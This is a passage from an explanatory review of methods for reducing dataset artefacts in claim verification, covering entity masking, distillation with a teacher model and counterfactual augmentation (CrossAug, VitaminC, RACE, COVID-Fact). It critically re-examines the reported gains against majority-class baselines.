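Plain tags keep the sentence readable but don't show which mentions refer to the same entity. Overlap-aware tags add an identifier, in which "c" marks an entity that appears in the claim, "e" marks one that appears only in the evidence, and a number distinguishes entities of the same category. When "organization-c1" appears in both texts, the verifier can match the two mentions without access to the organisation's name.

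The difference matters for claims like the earlier one about *Bullitt*, which Peter Yates directed and Phillip D'Antoni produced. Plain tags reduce the evidence to a person directing the film and a person producing it. The claims "Yates directed *Bullitt*" and "D'Antoni directed *Bullitt*" both become "person directed miscellaneous", so the verifier has to give them the same label, although the first is supported and the second refuted. With overlap-aware tags, the director in the evidence is "person-c1" when the claim is about Yates and "person-e1" when it is about D'Antoni.

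Supersense tags extend the method to other words by replacing them with broad classes from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. In the example, "entered" becomes "motion" and "service" becomes "act". This removes much of the meaning, and some of the tags are odd. In the part of the sentence omitted above, the software classed the A380's first flight as "cognition".

The software also tagged the aircraft inconsistently. It recognised "Airbus A380" as a name in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so "misc-c1" has no matching tag there. A model could have matched "A380" in both sentences of the original text, but the tagging error removed this overlap, which the identifiers are meant to preserve.

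Decomposable attention starts with a pre-trained list of numbers for each word, but no such list exists for tags such as "person-c1". Suntwal and colleagues created one by adding a little random noise to the numbers for "person", which made each tag's numbers distinct but kept them close to those of its category.

Even perfect tagging would leave many of FEVER's cues. Masking names would remove "Wyatt Earp" from the NEI claims, but not "did not" or "failed to" from the refuted ones. Supersense tags might also replace verbs such as "refused" and "failed", but they have no class for "not". A verifier trained on masked names could therefore still do badly on a symmetric test set.

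### Turning FEVER's labels into FNC's

Suntwal and colleagues trained models on FEVER and tested them on FNC, then did the reverse. In FNC, a headline serves as the claim and a news article as the evidence. The articles average about 400 words, according to *Combining Similarity Features and Deep Representation Learning for Stance Detection* (2018), whereas FEVER's evidence is usually one or a few sentences. *Transfer Learning from Transformers to Fake News Challenge Stance Detection (FNC-1) Task* (2019) reports that FNC's organisers created the pairs labelled "unrelated" by randomly matching headlines and articles on different topics.

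FEVER has three labels and FNC has four, so the researchers relabelled the FEVER training data to match the FNC test data. Supported became "agree" and refuted became "disagree". NEI pairs became "discuss" if their evidence came from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim, and "unrelated" if it was a random sentence.

| FEVER label | Becomes | Share of FEVER training data (%) | Share of FNC test data (%) |
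|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Agree | 55.1 | 7.5 |
| Refuted | Disagree | 20.4 | 2.7 |
| NEI, nearest page | Discuss | 4.1 | 17.6 |
| NEI, random sentence | Unrelated | 20.4 | 72.2 |

The FEVER shares come from a follow-up by the same group, *Towards the Necessity for Debiasing Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Panenghat, Suntwal and colleagues, 2020). The 2019 paper says that the mapping made the label distribution similar to FNC's, but this is true only of the division of NEI into "discuss" and "unrelated". "Agree" is the correct label for more than half of the relabelled training examples but only one in thirteen test pairs.

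To train on FNC and test on FEVER, the researchers merged FNC's "discuss" and "unrelated" labels into NEI. About 91% of the FNC training pairs were then NEI, compared with a third of the FEVER test claims.

The labels don't match exactly in meaning either. An article that reports a rumour in detail without endorsing it counts as "discuss" in FNC. The nearest equivalent in FEVER is a Wikipedia sentence on the right subject that lacks the relevant fact. A low transfer score can therefore come from unfamiliar names, from a different mix of labels or from different definitions, and masking addresses only the names.

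### Identity matters more than hiding the name

The table gives the accuracies that Suntwal and colleagues report, in percent. The last row adds the majority-class rate of each test set.

| Text the model reads | FEVER to FEVER | FEVER to FNC | FNC to FNC | FNC to FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 83.43 | 48.86 | 68.99 | 41.16 |
| Names deleted | 75.34 | 40.23 | 66.45 | 33.33 |
| Plain tags | 76.23 | 46.27 | 69.40 | 35.72 |
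| Overlap-aware tags | 82.31 | 53.59 | 65.85 | 46.47 |
| Overlap-aware and supersense tags | 75.26 | 46.71 | 45.51 | 51.77 |
| Always the most common label | 33.33 | 72.20 | 72.20 | 33.33 |

Overlap-aware tags raised accuracy by 4.7 points when models were trained on FEVER and tested on FNC, and by 5.3 points in the other direction. They lowered in-domain accuracy by 1.1 points on FEVER and 3.1 on FNC. The paper's largest gain, 10.6 points, came from adding supersense tags when training on FNC and testing on FEVER.

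Plain tags lowered out-of-domain accuracy in both transfers, by 2.6 and 5.4 points, and supersense tags lowered it by 2.2 points from FEVER to FNC, although the paper states that "all of our masking approaches improve accuracy" out of domain. The paper also reports in-domain losses of only a few points, but the losses with supersense tags were 8 points on FEVER and 23 on FNC. The model with the 10.6-point gain had therefore become much worse at the task it was trained for.

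Masking names alone hurt performance. It helped only when the tags also showed which entities the two texts shared. Compared with plain tags, these identifiers raised scores by 7.3 points for models trained on FEVER and tested on FNC, and by 10.8 points in the other direction.

With names deleted, the model trained on FNC scored exactly the majority-class rate on FEVER. It probably answered NEI every time, since 91% of its training data was NEI. The other models trained on FNC may have had a milder form of the same tendency. If so, part of masking's effect was to make them use the other labels more often.

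The size of the gain is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Suntwal and colleagues trained models on FEVER and tested them on FNC, reporting 40.45% for the unmasked model and 52.60% for the one with overlap-aware tags, a gain of about 12 points. In the final version, the unmasked model scored 8 points higher and the masked model 1 point higher, which reduced the gain to 4.7 points. Neither version explains the change or gives results for repeated training runs. If differences in training caused the 8-point change in the unmasked model's score, they could also account for the 4.7-point gain.

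### Always answering "unrelated"

Of the 25,413 FNC test pairs, 18,349 are unrelated, so a program that always answers "unrelated" would be 72.2% accurate. If the FNC columns show accuracy, every model in the table scored lower than that on FNC, including the models trained on it.

The errors must include many easy cases. At 53.59% accuracy, the model with overlap-aware tags mislabelled about 11,800 pairs. Only 7,064 pairs in the test set are related, so at least 4,700 of the errors were on unrelated pairs, about a quarter of all such pairs. The competition's third-placed system, from *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge*, separated related from unrelated pairs with 96.55% accuracy after training on FNC.

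Alternatively, the table's figures may be FNC scores, the competition's official measure. The caption calls them accuracies, but the introduction gives the 4.7-point gain in "FNC score". *Taking a Stance on Fake News* (2019) explains that the organisers proposed a weighted measure because the labels are so unevenly distributed. A system earns a quarter of a point for each unrelated pair it recognises. For a related pair, it earns a quarter of a point for recognising that the texts are related, and another three quarters for the right stance. The organisers then divide the total by the maximum possible score. The third-placed system scored 81.72% on this measure, while always answering "unrelated" scores 39.4%.

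If the columns contain official scores, the unmasked model's 48.86% is 9 points above the trivial answer's score and the masked model's 53.59% is 14 points above it, which would be a modest but real success. Scores for each label would show whether the columns do contain official scores, and which ability improved. Overlap-aware tags make unrelated pairs easy to spot, because few of the claim's identifiers recur in an article on another topic. The gain could come mainly from those pairs, with little improvement in telling agreement from disagreement.

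### New cues in place of old ones

Panenghat and colleagues looked at individual headlines that the model labelled correctly only after masking. One says that Trump fired Comey over the mishandling of Clinton's emails. The right label is "disagree", but the unmasked model predicted "agree" and gave high attention weights to "fired" and "Clinton". The researchers attribute the mistake to a bias in the training data, where "Clinton" goes with "agree" in 63% of cases and with "disagree" in 37%.

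That comparison lacks a baseline. Among training pairs labelled "agree" or "disagree", 73% are "agree" in the relabelled FEVER data and 81% in FNC. The figure for "Clinton" is 63%, so the name is less associated with "agree" than a typical word is. The model's general preference for "agree" therefore explains the mistake at least as well as the name does.

The tags can themselves become cues. In the relabelled FEVER training data, "person-c1" goes with "agree" in 62.4% of cases, compared with 55.1% of the data overall, and with "unrelated" in 12.4%, compared with 20.4%. Panenghat and colleagues conclude that masking removed some biases but created new ones. Some of the association between tag and label may be legitimate information. If the counts include the evidence, "person-c1" will be more frequent in related pairs, because it appears again whenever the evidence mentions the person in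 the claim.

The masked model had most trouble with "discuss". Among the errors Panenghat and colleagues sampled, 84% of the wrong "agree" answers should have been "discuss". In one, the headline said that the computer company HP would split in two, but the article reported the plan as a rumour from the *Wall Street Journal*. They attribute these errors to the subtlety of neutral language. If the model was trained on FEVER, a simpler explanation is the label mapping, under which "discuss" made up only 4% of the training data.

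They also tried masking on textual entailment, where the results depended on the model and the subject. On MNLI, overlap-aware masking raised the in-domain accuracy of decomposable attention from 60.95% to 64.52%, but slightly lowered that of ESIM, the stronger of the two models they tested, from 68.84% to 68.14%. When they trained decomposable attention on MNLI and tested it on MedNLI, a medical entailment dataset, masking barely changed accuracy (51.47% without it and 51.57% with it). They suspect this is because CoreNLP recognises people and organisations but has no categories for diseases or symptoms. A verifier for medical claims would need a tagger that includes such medical categories.

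### Adding a teacher that reads the names

Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021), in *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, tried to recover information that masking removes. They point out that replacing "China" with "country" hides the fact that a text is about Asia, which may matter. They changed the 2019 method by using FIGER, a tagger with much finer categories, and by training two copies of BERT together. The student copy reads masked text, while the teacher copy reads the same examples unmasked.

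Both copies learn from the correct labels through cross-entropy, a loss that is large when a model gives the correct label a low probability. A third term, the consistency loss, is the average squared difference between the probabilities that the two copies give to each label. For *K* labels and a correct label *y*, the total with equal weights is

loss = −ln *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y*) − ln *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y*) + (1/*K*) × Σ (*p*<sub>student</sub>(*k*) − *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*k*))²

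where the sum runs over the labels *k*. The paper doesn't state the weights. Suppose that both copies read the claim that D'Antoni directed *Bullitt*, whose correct label is refuted, and give these invented probabilities:

| Label | Teacher | Student | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Refuted | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| NEI | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The student's cross-entropy is −ln 0.30, or 1.20, and the teacher's is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. The squared differences average 0.26/3, or 0.09, so the total is 1.65. Training adjusts the models to reduce this total.

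If the student's probability for refuted rises to 0.60, its cross-entropy falls to 0.51, however it divides the other 0.40 between supported and NEI. The consistency loss depends on that division. It is 0.007 if the student gives 0.30 to supported and 0.10 to NEI, and 0.020 if those two values are swapped. The teacher therefore adds information about which wrong answers are more plausible. After training, only the student is needed to label a claim, though the text still has to go through the tagger.

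These are the accuracies for BERT, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | FEVER to FEVER | FEVER to FNC | FNC to FNC | FNC to FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 94.15 | 68.93 | 96.39 | 73.21 |
| Fine-grained tags | 91.97 | 54.27 | 96.22 | 62.99 |
| Fine-grained tags, with teacher | 89.42 | 73.14 | 98.89 | 74.58 |

Masking alone lowered BERT's accuracy by 14.7 points from FEVER to FNC and by 10.2 points in the other direction, while its in-domain accuracy hardly changed. Mithun and colleagues conclude that the tags discarded useful information. Masking may also hurt BERT more than decomposable attention because BERT learned a great deal about ordinary words in pre-training but nothing about tags such as "personC1". The student trained with the teacher scored 4.2 and 1.4 points above unmasked BERT in the same two directions.

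The published table has two more rows, labelled as BERT with the older overlap-aware and supersense tags. All eight figures in these rows are identical to the 2019 paper's results for decomposable attention, so they don't measure how BERT performs with those tags. Mithun and colleagues chose FIGER for the student because it gave the best out-of-domain results among the masked models in the table, so their choice was based partly on comparing BERT with decomposable attention.

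### Testing the 2021 gains

The student's 73.14% on FNC is 0.9 points above the test set's majority-class rate, or about 240 of 25,413 pairs. Unmasked BERT scored 68.93%, below that rate. If the figures come from the development data that the researchers split off from FNC's training set, where the rate should be about 73.1%, the student's advantage disappears. The student may have predicted "unrelated" for almost every pair, or it may have used all four labels and made many mistakes. The paper reports neither macro-F1 nor results for each label, so readers cannot tell which happened.

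BERT also processed less than a third of an average FNC article, because Mithun and colleagues limited its input to 128 word pieces for the claim and evidence combined.

The result on FEVER is harder to dismiss. The researchers took this test set at random from FEVER's training data, in which 55% of claims are supported, so the majority-class rate is about 55% instead of 33%. The student's 74.58% is well above that. However, the random split makes the in-domain scores easier to reach, because different versions of one annotator's claim can end up in both the training and test sets. FEVER's own split prevents this.

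The 1.4-point gain on FEVER is small compared with the differences between baselines. A second paper from the same year, *Students Who Study Together Learn Better* (Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu, 2021), reports new results for the same type of BERT without masking. Trained on FEVER and tested on FNC, this model scored 66.68%, compared with 68.93% in the first paper. Its in-domain accuracy on FEVER was 90.88%, compared with 94.15%. A version of BERT that ignores capital letters, trained on FNC without masking or a teacher, scored 76.59% on FEVER, 2 points better than the student. The first paper reports that its gains are statistically significant, but its test resampled the results and doesn't show how much the gains would vary with a different training setup.

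Mithun and colleagues did not test a student model that receives unmasked text and learns from the same kind of teacher. Training two models to agree often helps whatever their input, because it makes each less likely to give extreme predictions on odd examples. The researchers mention this effect as a possible explanation, but their comparison can't separate it from the effect of masking. If a student given unmasked text improved as much, the tags would have contributed nothing.

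Their second paper comes closest to supplying that control. In it, they train four copies of a model together. One copy gets the original text, and the other three get text with CoreNLP's overlap-aware tags, FIGER's broad categories and FIGER's fine categories, respectively. Each copy learns from the correct labels and from the predictions of the other three, and they keep the best copy at the end.

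| Model | FEVER to FNC, trained alone | FEVER to FNC, trained in a group | FNC to FEVER, trained alone | FNC to FEVER, trained in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini BERT | 69.50 | 73.06 | 54.11 | 74.46 |
| BERT, cased | 66.68 | 75.37 | 73.78 | 75.51 |
| BERT, uncased | 64.21 | 73.61 | 76.59 | 77.67 |

When the group trained on FEVER, the procedure selected the copy that used the original text, so the two full-size models made their gains of 9 points without masked input. Training alongside the masked copies may still have helped. When the group trained on FNC, the procedure usually selected the copy with overlap-aware tags, and only the small Mini BERT improved significantly, by 20 points. The full-size models gained less than 2.

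The paper doesn't make clear which data the researchers used to choose the best copy. If they used the dataset they were testing on, the selection would inflate the scores. The full-size models also lost about 6 points in-domain on FEVER. Even so, the pattern suggests that most of the benefit in transfer from FEVER to FNC comes from training models together. The best of these FNC scores, 75.37%, is 3 points above the score for always answering "unrelated".

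### Choosing what to mask

Names are the natural words to mask first, because a sentence stays readable when tags replace them. It is worth checking beforehand, with LMI or a similar count, that names predict labels in the training data. If the main problem is phrases such as "failed to", masking names won't solve it, and a correction such as product of experts, which changes the training but not the text, may be more suitable. Masking verbs and common nouns as well seems hard to justify from the published results, which show one large gain, one loss and large drops in in-domain performance.

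It is less clear how fine the tags should be. Finer tags preserve more meaning but give the tagger more opportunities for error. In the second 2021 paper's example, "J. R. R. Tolkien created Gimli", the coarser CoreNLP tags correctly give "personC1 created personC2". FIGER's finer tags give "authorC1 created locationC1", which mislabels Gimli, a dwarf, as a place. They also label one of Tolkien's later appearances in the evidence "authorE1", as if he were a different author. Anyone planning to mask a dataset should read a sample of the output and count how often the same entity receives different identifiers.

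For decomposable attention, tags that kept identity worked clearly better than plain tags. The 2021 papers don't compare the two for BERT. The nearest recent comparison is on a related task, deciding whether politicians answer the questions they are asked. In *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Sage and Greco (2026) trained RoBERTa on questions and answers from interviews with US presidents to classify each answer as clear, ambivalent or a refusal. They masked only the names of people and kept the rest of the training the same.

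| Names in the text | Macro-F1, average of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0.585 | 0.013 |
| One tag for every person | 0.570 | 0.006 |
| A numbered tag for each person | 0.566 | 0.016 |

Neither mask helped, and numbering the people made no clear difference. With 308 test examples and three runs, differences of this size could be due to chance. The numbered tags also depended on matching similar spellings, so an error could give two people the same tag or one person two tags. Sage and Greco caution that masking might still help with interviews from other sources or speakers, which they didn't test. Masking ought to be most useful there, and researchers in fake-news detection have tried a related correction for names when models trained on old news are used to classify later stories.

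RoBERTa dates from 2019. Sage and Greco also tested GPT-5.2, a much newer language model, on the same task, but only with the names left in. Masking may affect such a model less, because it can sometimes work out a hidden name from the rest of the sentence. For example, it might identify the Airbus A380 from a claim that the aircraft entered service with Singapore Airlines in October 2007.

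## Rewriting claims and evidence so that words no longer predict labels

Counterfactual augmentation adds training examples in which the words a verifier might misuse go with a different label, whereas masking hides those words. If "did not" occurs mostly in refuted claims, for instance, one adds supported claims that contain it. Each new example is an old one altered just enough to change the correct label, so a verifier can label both correctly only if its prediction depends on the alteration. In principle, this approach can weaken any cue, including negations, which masking names doesn't affect.

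The symmetric test set follows the same idea, but people wrote its new sentences by hand. *Automatic Fact-guided Sentence Modification* (2019) describes an early way to automate this for training data. A model rewrites the evidence to agree with a false claim, so that the same claim appears with both labels. CrossAug (2021) rewrites the claim as well.

### From one supported pair to four

Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, start from FEVER pairs labelled supported and treat each one as follows:

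1. Write a false version of the claim. BART, a pre-trained language model that turns one text into another, does this after training on pairs of true and false claims from a dataset called WikiFactCheck-English.
2. Compare the two claims to find the words that changed. Search the evidence for the original words and replace them with the new ones.
3. Pair each claim with each version of the evidence.

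Their example is a claim about the film *Little Miss Sunshine*:

| Claim | Evidence, shortened | Label | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was filmed over 30 days. | Filming took place over 30 days in Arizona. | Supported | Nothing |
| It was filmed less than 10 days. | Filming took place over 30 days in Arizona. | Refuted | Claim |
| It was filmed over 30 days. | Filming took place less than 10 days in Arizona. | Refuted | Evidence |
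| It was filmed less than 10 days. | Filming took place less than 10 days in Arizona. | Supported | Both |

Neither the claim nor the evidence alone now predicts the label within this group, as in the symmetric set. The new sentences are a little ungrammatical because the program swaps phrases without adjusting the words around them.

Many claims do not get the full set of four. The second step is a plain word search, so it fails when the evidence states the fact in different words, and Lee and colleagues skip it when more than three words have changed. In either case, they add only the refuted pair in the second row. In samples with equal numbers of each label, the procedure added 0.47 examples for every original one. Only a third of the originals were supported, so this is 1.4 new examples per supported claim, compared with the three that a full set would add. Fewer than half of the supported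 claims can therefore have received edited evidence.

The gap may affect the cue that CrossAug is meant to correct. If BART makes a claim false by inserting "not", it replaces no word that the program could look up in the evidence. The only new example would then be a refuted claim containing "not", which strengthens the association between "not" and the refuted label.

### CrossAug's gains outside the symmetric set

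Lee and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER with and without the new examples. They tested both versions on the symmetric set, on adversarial claims that entrants in a FEVER competition wrote to defeat FEVER-trained models, and on Fool Me Twice, whose claims come from a game between crowd-workers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five training runs. The last row shows product of experts for comparison.

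| Training | FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial | Fool Me Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.2 ± 0.4 | 58.8 ± 1.3 | 49.7 ± 0.4 | 40.8 ± 0.4 |
| With paraphrased claims | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 59.0 ± 1.4 | 52.5 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 0.7 |
| CrossAug, new claims only | 85.7 ± 0.3 | 61.0 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 0.9 | 43.1 ± 0.4 |
| CrossAug, new evidence only | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 67.1 ± 1.0 | 51.5 ± 0.4 | 43.7 ± 1.0 |
| CrossAug, complete | 85.3 ± 0.7 | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 51.8 ± 1.0 | 44.2 ± 1.3 |
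| Product of experts | 86.5 ± 0.4 | 65.3 ± 1.7 | 51.1 ± 1.2 | 46.7 ± 1.1 |

Most of the 10-point gain on the symmetric set comes from new evidence for old claims, which gives the same claim both labels. New claims alone added only 2 points, and paraphrases, which keep the label, added no reliable gain. A model trained with CrossAug on 1% of FEVER's training examples (2,427) beat the ordinary model trained on all of them.

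However, CrossAug crosses altered claims with altered evidence from FEVER, which is almost exactly how people built the symmetric test, so some of its gain on that test may come from the resemblance. On the other two tests, which have no such connection, CrossAug gained 2 and 3 points. Simple paraphrasing did at least as well on the adversarial claims, and product of experts did better on Fool Me Twice. Lee and colleagues claim the greatest overall improvement, but CrossAug's average lead over product of experts across the four tests is 0.16 points, far too small to be meaningful given the variation between runs.

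The scores on those two tests are also low in absolute terms. Guessing between supported and refuted would give about 50% on a balanced set, but Lee and colleagues don't report the label mix of either test.

### Evidence that Wikipedia's editors changed

A more laborious solution is to find evidence that already exists in two versions. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, found such evidence in Wikipedia's revision history. They gathered about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to select about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Human annotators confirmed 107,056 of them.

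For each confirmed revision, annotators wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports and another that only the new one supports. For example, one revision changed the worldwide sales figure for Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 to 5.264 million, and the annotators wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above it. They avoided copying figures from the evidence where they could, because a model could otherwise identify the supported pairs by matching numbers. If a revision only added or removed a fact, the other version of the sentence neither supported nor refuted the claim, and that pair got the NEI label.

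The resulting dataset, VitaminC, has 325,724 pairs from real revisions. Another 163,180 come from FEVER, for which annotators invented revisions, as in the symmetric set. Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on various mixtures. The table shows the accuracy of the larger version of ALBERT, in percent, and its last column gives the share of FEVER claims whose verdict changed when contrary evidence replaced the original. ANLI is a set of entailment examples that people wrote to fool existing models.

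| Training data | FEVER | Real revisions | Adversarial | Symmetric | ANLI | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5 | 58.6 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 36.0 | 64.6 |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.8 | 61.2 | 70.0 | 89.8 | 37.7 | 70.4 |
| VitaminC | 76.0 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 94.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 |
| VitaminC and FEVER | 96.1 | 88.9 | 80.9 | 94.8 | 40.3 | 90.9 |

VitaminC is hard for FEVER-trained models. Their 58.6% accuracy on claim-evidence pairs from real revisions is only 8 points above the majority-class rate, since half of those pairs are supported.

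The gains from training on VitaminC depend on whether it is combined with FEVER. Schuster and colleagues highlight improvements of 10 points on adversarial fact verification and 6 on adversarial entailment (ANLI). Those figures match the model trained on VitaminC alone, which scored 20 points lower on FEVER than the FEVER-trained model. The model trained on both datasets kept nearly all of the FEVER score and gained 8 and 4 points, so these smaller gains are the ones to expect when adding VitaminC to existing data. Even the better ANLI score, 42.7%, is poor for a test with three labels.

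More data can't explain the improvement on adversarial claims, since adding MNLI to FEVER lowered the score on those claims. Schuster and colleagues also kept the training set at 100,000 supported and refuted pairs while varying the share from VitaminC. The model did better on the adversarial and symmetric sets as that share increased.

Both of those sets rely on Wikipedia, however. The best evidence from other kinds of text comes from MNLI, whose sentences are drawn from many genres. A model trained only on VitaminC labelled 79% of MNLI's pairs correctly, whereas one trained only on FEVER labelled 38% correctly, which is close to chance. MNLI tests textual entailment and contains no claims that people made in earnest, so this result doesn't show how well a VitaminC-trained verifier would handle political or medical claims.

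### Claims that depend on several passages

Swapping a phrase in one sentence works poorly when the verdict depends on several sentences. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that the Rookie of the Year in a 1997 racing series drives the Ford Fusion in NASCAR. One passage names the rookie as Patrick Carpentier, and another says that Carpentier drives the Ford Fusion. His name connects the two passages but doesn't appear in the claim, so a program that compares only claims would never find it.

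Their method, RACE, begins with the evidence:

1. A separate model marks the sentences and words in the evidence that decide the verdict.
2. If the claim is supported, a program edits the names, dates, places and numbers among those words. It replaces "2006 model year" with "2008 model year", for example, or makes two people trade places, and repeats each change wherever the entity occurs. A RoBERTa verifier then has to agree that the edited evidence refutes the original claim. Refuted claims keep their evidence unedited.
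3. A language model writes ten new claims that fit this evidence, each mentioning at least one deciding entity from every passage.
4. The verifier compares the new claims with the original evidence and discards those whose label hasn't changed. Of the rest, the program keeps the one closest to the original in meaning and entities.

The main experiment adds the new claims to the training data, paired with the original evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on HoVer, a dataset of Wikipedia claims that need several passages, and tested it on political, scientific and health claims without the NEI label. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the language models that wrote RACE's claims in brackets. The last row gives the averages.

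| Test set | No additions | CrossAug | ChatGPT | RACE (T5-base) | RACE (T5-large) | RACE (BART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiHop (politics) | 48.7 | 54.6 | 44.5 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| SciFact (science) | 62.8 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 61.2 |
| HealthVer (health) | 55.0 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 47.0 |
| PubHealth (health) | 53.0 | 39.2 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 | 42.8 |
| Average | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 56.8 | 55.6 | 49.5 |

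RACE gained 2 points on average with T5-base and lost 5 with BART, yet Zhu and colleagues call the method independent of the generation model. They also describe its out-of-domain improvements as significant, but the gains with T5-base on PolitiHop and SciFact are only five claims each. This count follows from the reported scores, which all correspond to whole numbers of claims out of 119 for PolitiHop and 188 for SciFact.

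On SciFact, the best RACE model also scores slightly lower than a trivial model that always answers "supported". That model would score about 66%, because about two thirds of SciFact's development claims are supported once NEI claims are removed.

ChatGPT's examples lowered accuracy on all four sets, and CrossAug's lowered it on three, including by 14 points on PubHealth. Wrong labels may explain these losses. A classifier assigned the intended label to only 31% of CrossAug's new claims and 42% of ChatGPT's, compared with 95% of RACE's. The comparison favours RACE because it had already used a similar classifier to remove its failures, but its rate was 84% even before that filtering.

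RACE looks worse in the samples themselves. One original claim says that a 1994 British romantic comedy with Charlotte Coleman featured the song "Love". CrossAug returned the claim unchanged, so labelling it as refuted in the training data would be an error. ChatGPT changed "British" to "American", producing a claim that the evidence refutes. RACE wrote that Marmalade Atkins directed a 1948 comedy in which Reg Presley played Charlotte Coleman. Atkins is a fictional character, Presley was the songwriter, and the evidence mentions no such film, so NEI would be at least as good a label as refuted.

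### Replacing one word and getting the label wrong

COVID-Fact gives a direct measurement of how often automatic rewriting produces a wrong label. Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021), in *COVID-Fact*, collected true claims from post titles on a moderated Reddit forum about the pandemic and generated the false ones by replacing a word:

1. BERT, trained to classify SciFact claims, ranks the words of the true claim by attention weight.
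2. RoBERTa, further trained on COVID-19 research, suggests between 10 and 30 replacements that fit the context.
3. An entailment model scores from 0 to 1 how strongly each new claim contradicts the original. Up to three claims that score above a threshold enter the dataset as refuted.

To set the threshold, the researchers asked crowd-workers to judge candidates for 150 claims. At 0.9, the value they chose, precision was 76%, meaning that people saw a contradiction in only about three quarters of the claims that passed. At 0.995 precision rose to 93%, but far fewer claims would have passed. If the 76% carried over to the finished dataset, roughly 670 of its 2,790 refuted claims would have the wrong label. The examples that Saakyan and colleagues print show both good and bad replacements:

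| Original | Replacement | Does it contradict the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford vaccine triggers immune response | inhibits | Yes |
| Closed environments facilitate transmission | prevent | Yes |
| FDA takes key action | WHO | No, both agencies could have acted |
| trigger rare allergic reactions | systemic | No, a reaction can be both |
| people in UK receive | mice | No, and nobody is likely to claim it |
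| blocks SARS-CoV-2 | enchanced | Apparently meant to, but misspelt and in the wrong tense |

A verifier trained on such pairs can learn to answer "refuted" whenever a word in the claim has no counterpart in the evidence. This rule gives the dataset's label when the unmatched word is "mice" or "WHO" as well as when it is "inhibits", and COVID-Fact has no NEI claims from which the verifier could learn that an unmatched word doesn't always mean the claim is refuted.

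The replacements don't seem to have left an obvious cue in the claims. A claim-only RoBERTa reached 67.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 40%, almost exactly what always answering "refuted" would score on this test set. The data was still useful despite the noise. A RoBERTa model trained on COVID-Fact labelled 80.8% of SciFact's supported and refuted claims correctly, compared with 83.7% for one trained on SciFact.

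### Generators have habits too

Like FEVER's annotators, a language model can keep reusing the same patterns. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting (2024) had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B recreate part of SNLI, a standard entailment dataset in which the second sentence, or hypothesis, corresponds to the claim. BERT classifiers given only the hypothesis reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the new data.

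Language models produce some of the same artefacts as human annotators. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on the human-written SNLI correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's own evaluation set and 88% of GPT-4's version. Replacing annotators with GPT-4 therefore strengthened a known artefact.

These models wrote hypotheses for a given label, and nobody paired the hypotheses with contrary evidence. Crossing claims with evidence would remove such a cue, since every claim would occur with both labels. Methods that rewrite only the claim don't have this protection. If all the rewritten claims are refuted and all the originals are supported, a model can predict the label from the generator's style.

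In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a claim-only model trained on automatically generated and negated scientific claims did little better than chance on SciFact's development set, while one trained on SciFact's handwritten claims did well above chance. This shows that the generated claims don't share SciFact's artefacts. They could still have artefacts of their own, which only a test on held-out claims from the same generator would reveal.

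In *IBADR*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to control the generator without listing cues beforehand. They train a deliberately weak model on 500 FEVER examples. Such a model learns mostly shortcuts, so if it is confident of an example's correct label, the example probably contains one. They sort the training data into five groups by this confidence and train a GPT-2 generator to write examples for a given group and label. They then generate examples for the low-confidence groups, add them to the data and repeat the cycle five times.

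When Wang and colleagues requested only the lowest group, the generator settled into a single pattern, evidence that negates the claim with "not". They addressed this by drawing at random from the lower groups and retraining the weak model on the growing dataset. The final BERT model scored 70.0% on the symmetric set and 89.6% on FEVER, compared with 56.5% and 87.1% without the new data. They report this as an improvement on CrossAug, but the lead on the symmetric set is 1.1 points, and they copied CrossAug's 68.9% from the CrossAug paper instead of rerunning the method.

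### Data from newer language models

Stronger models write more fluent sentences, but their rewrites don't reliably change the label as requested. *iFlip* (2026) reports that giving a model feedback on its failed attempts and letting it try again roughly doubled the rate of successful label changes over a single request. Training on these rewrites doesn't always help either. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding generated counterfactuals made models less accurate on human-written counterfactuals for English entailment, although counterfactuals in several languages improved the results for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

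Recent projects therefore tend to specify which error a false claim should contain. For *InFi-Check* (2026), language models wrote claims grounded in a document and then produced nine false versions of each, one for each type of error. Only one claim in ten is correct, so a model that labelled every claim false would be 90% accurate, and a claim-only check would be especially useful. Other projects rely on a second model to catch mistakes. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes 87,517 claims about economic tables that two language models both approved, but one of the models had also written the claims, which makes it a less independent judge.

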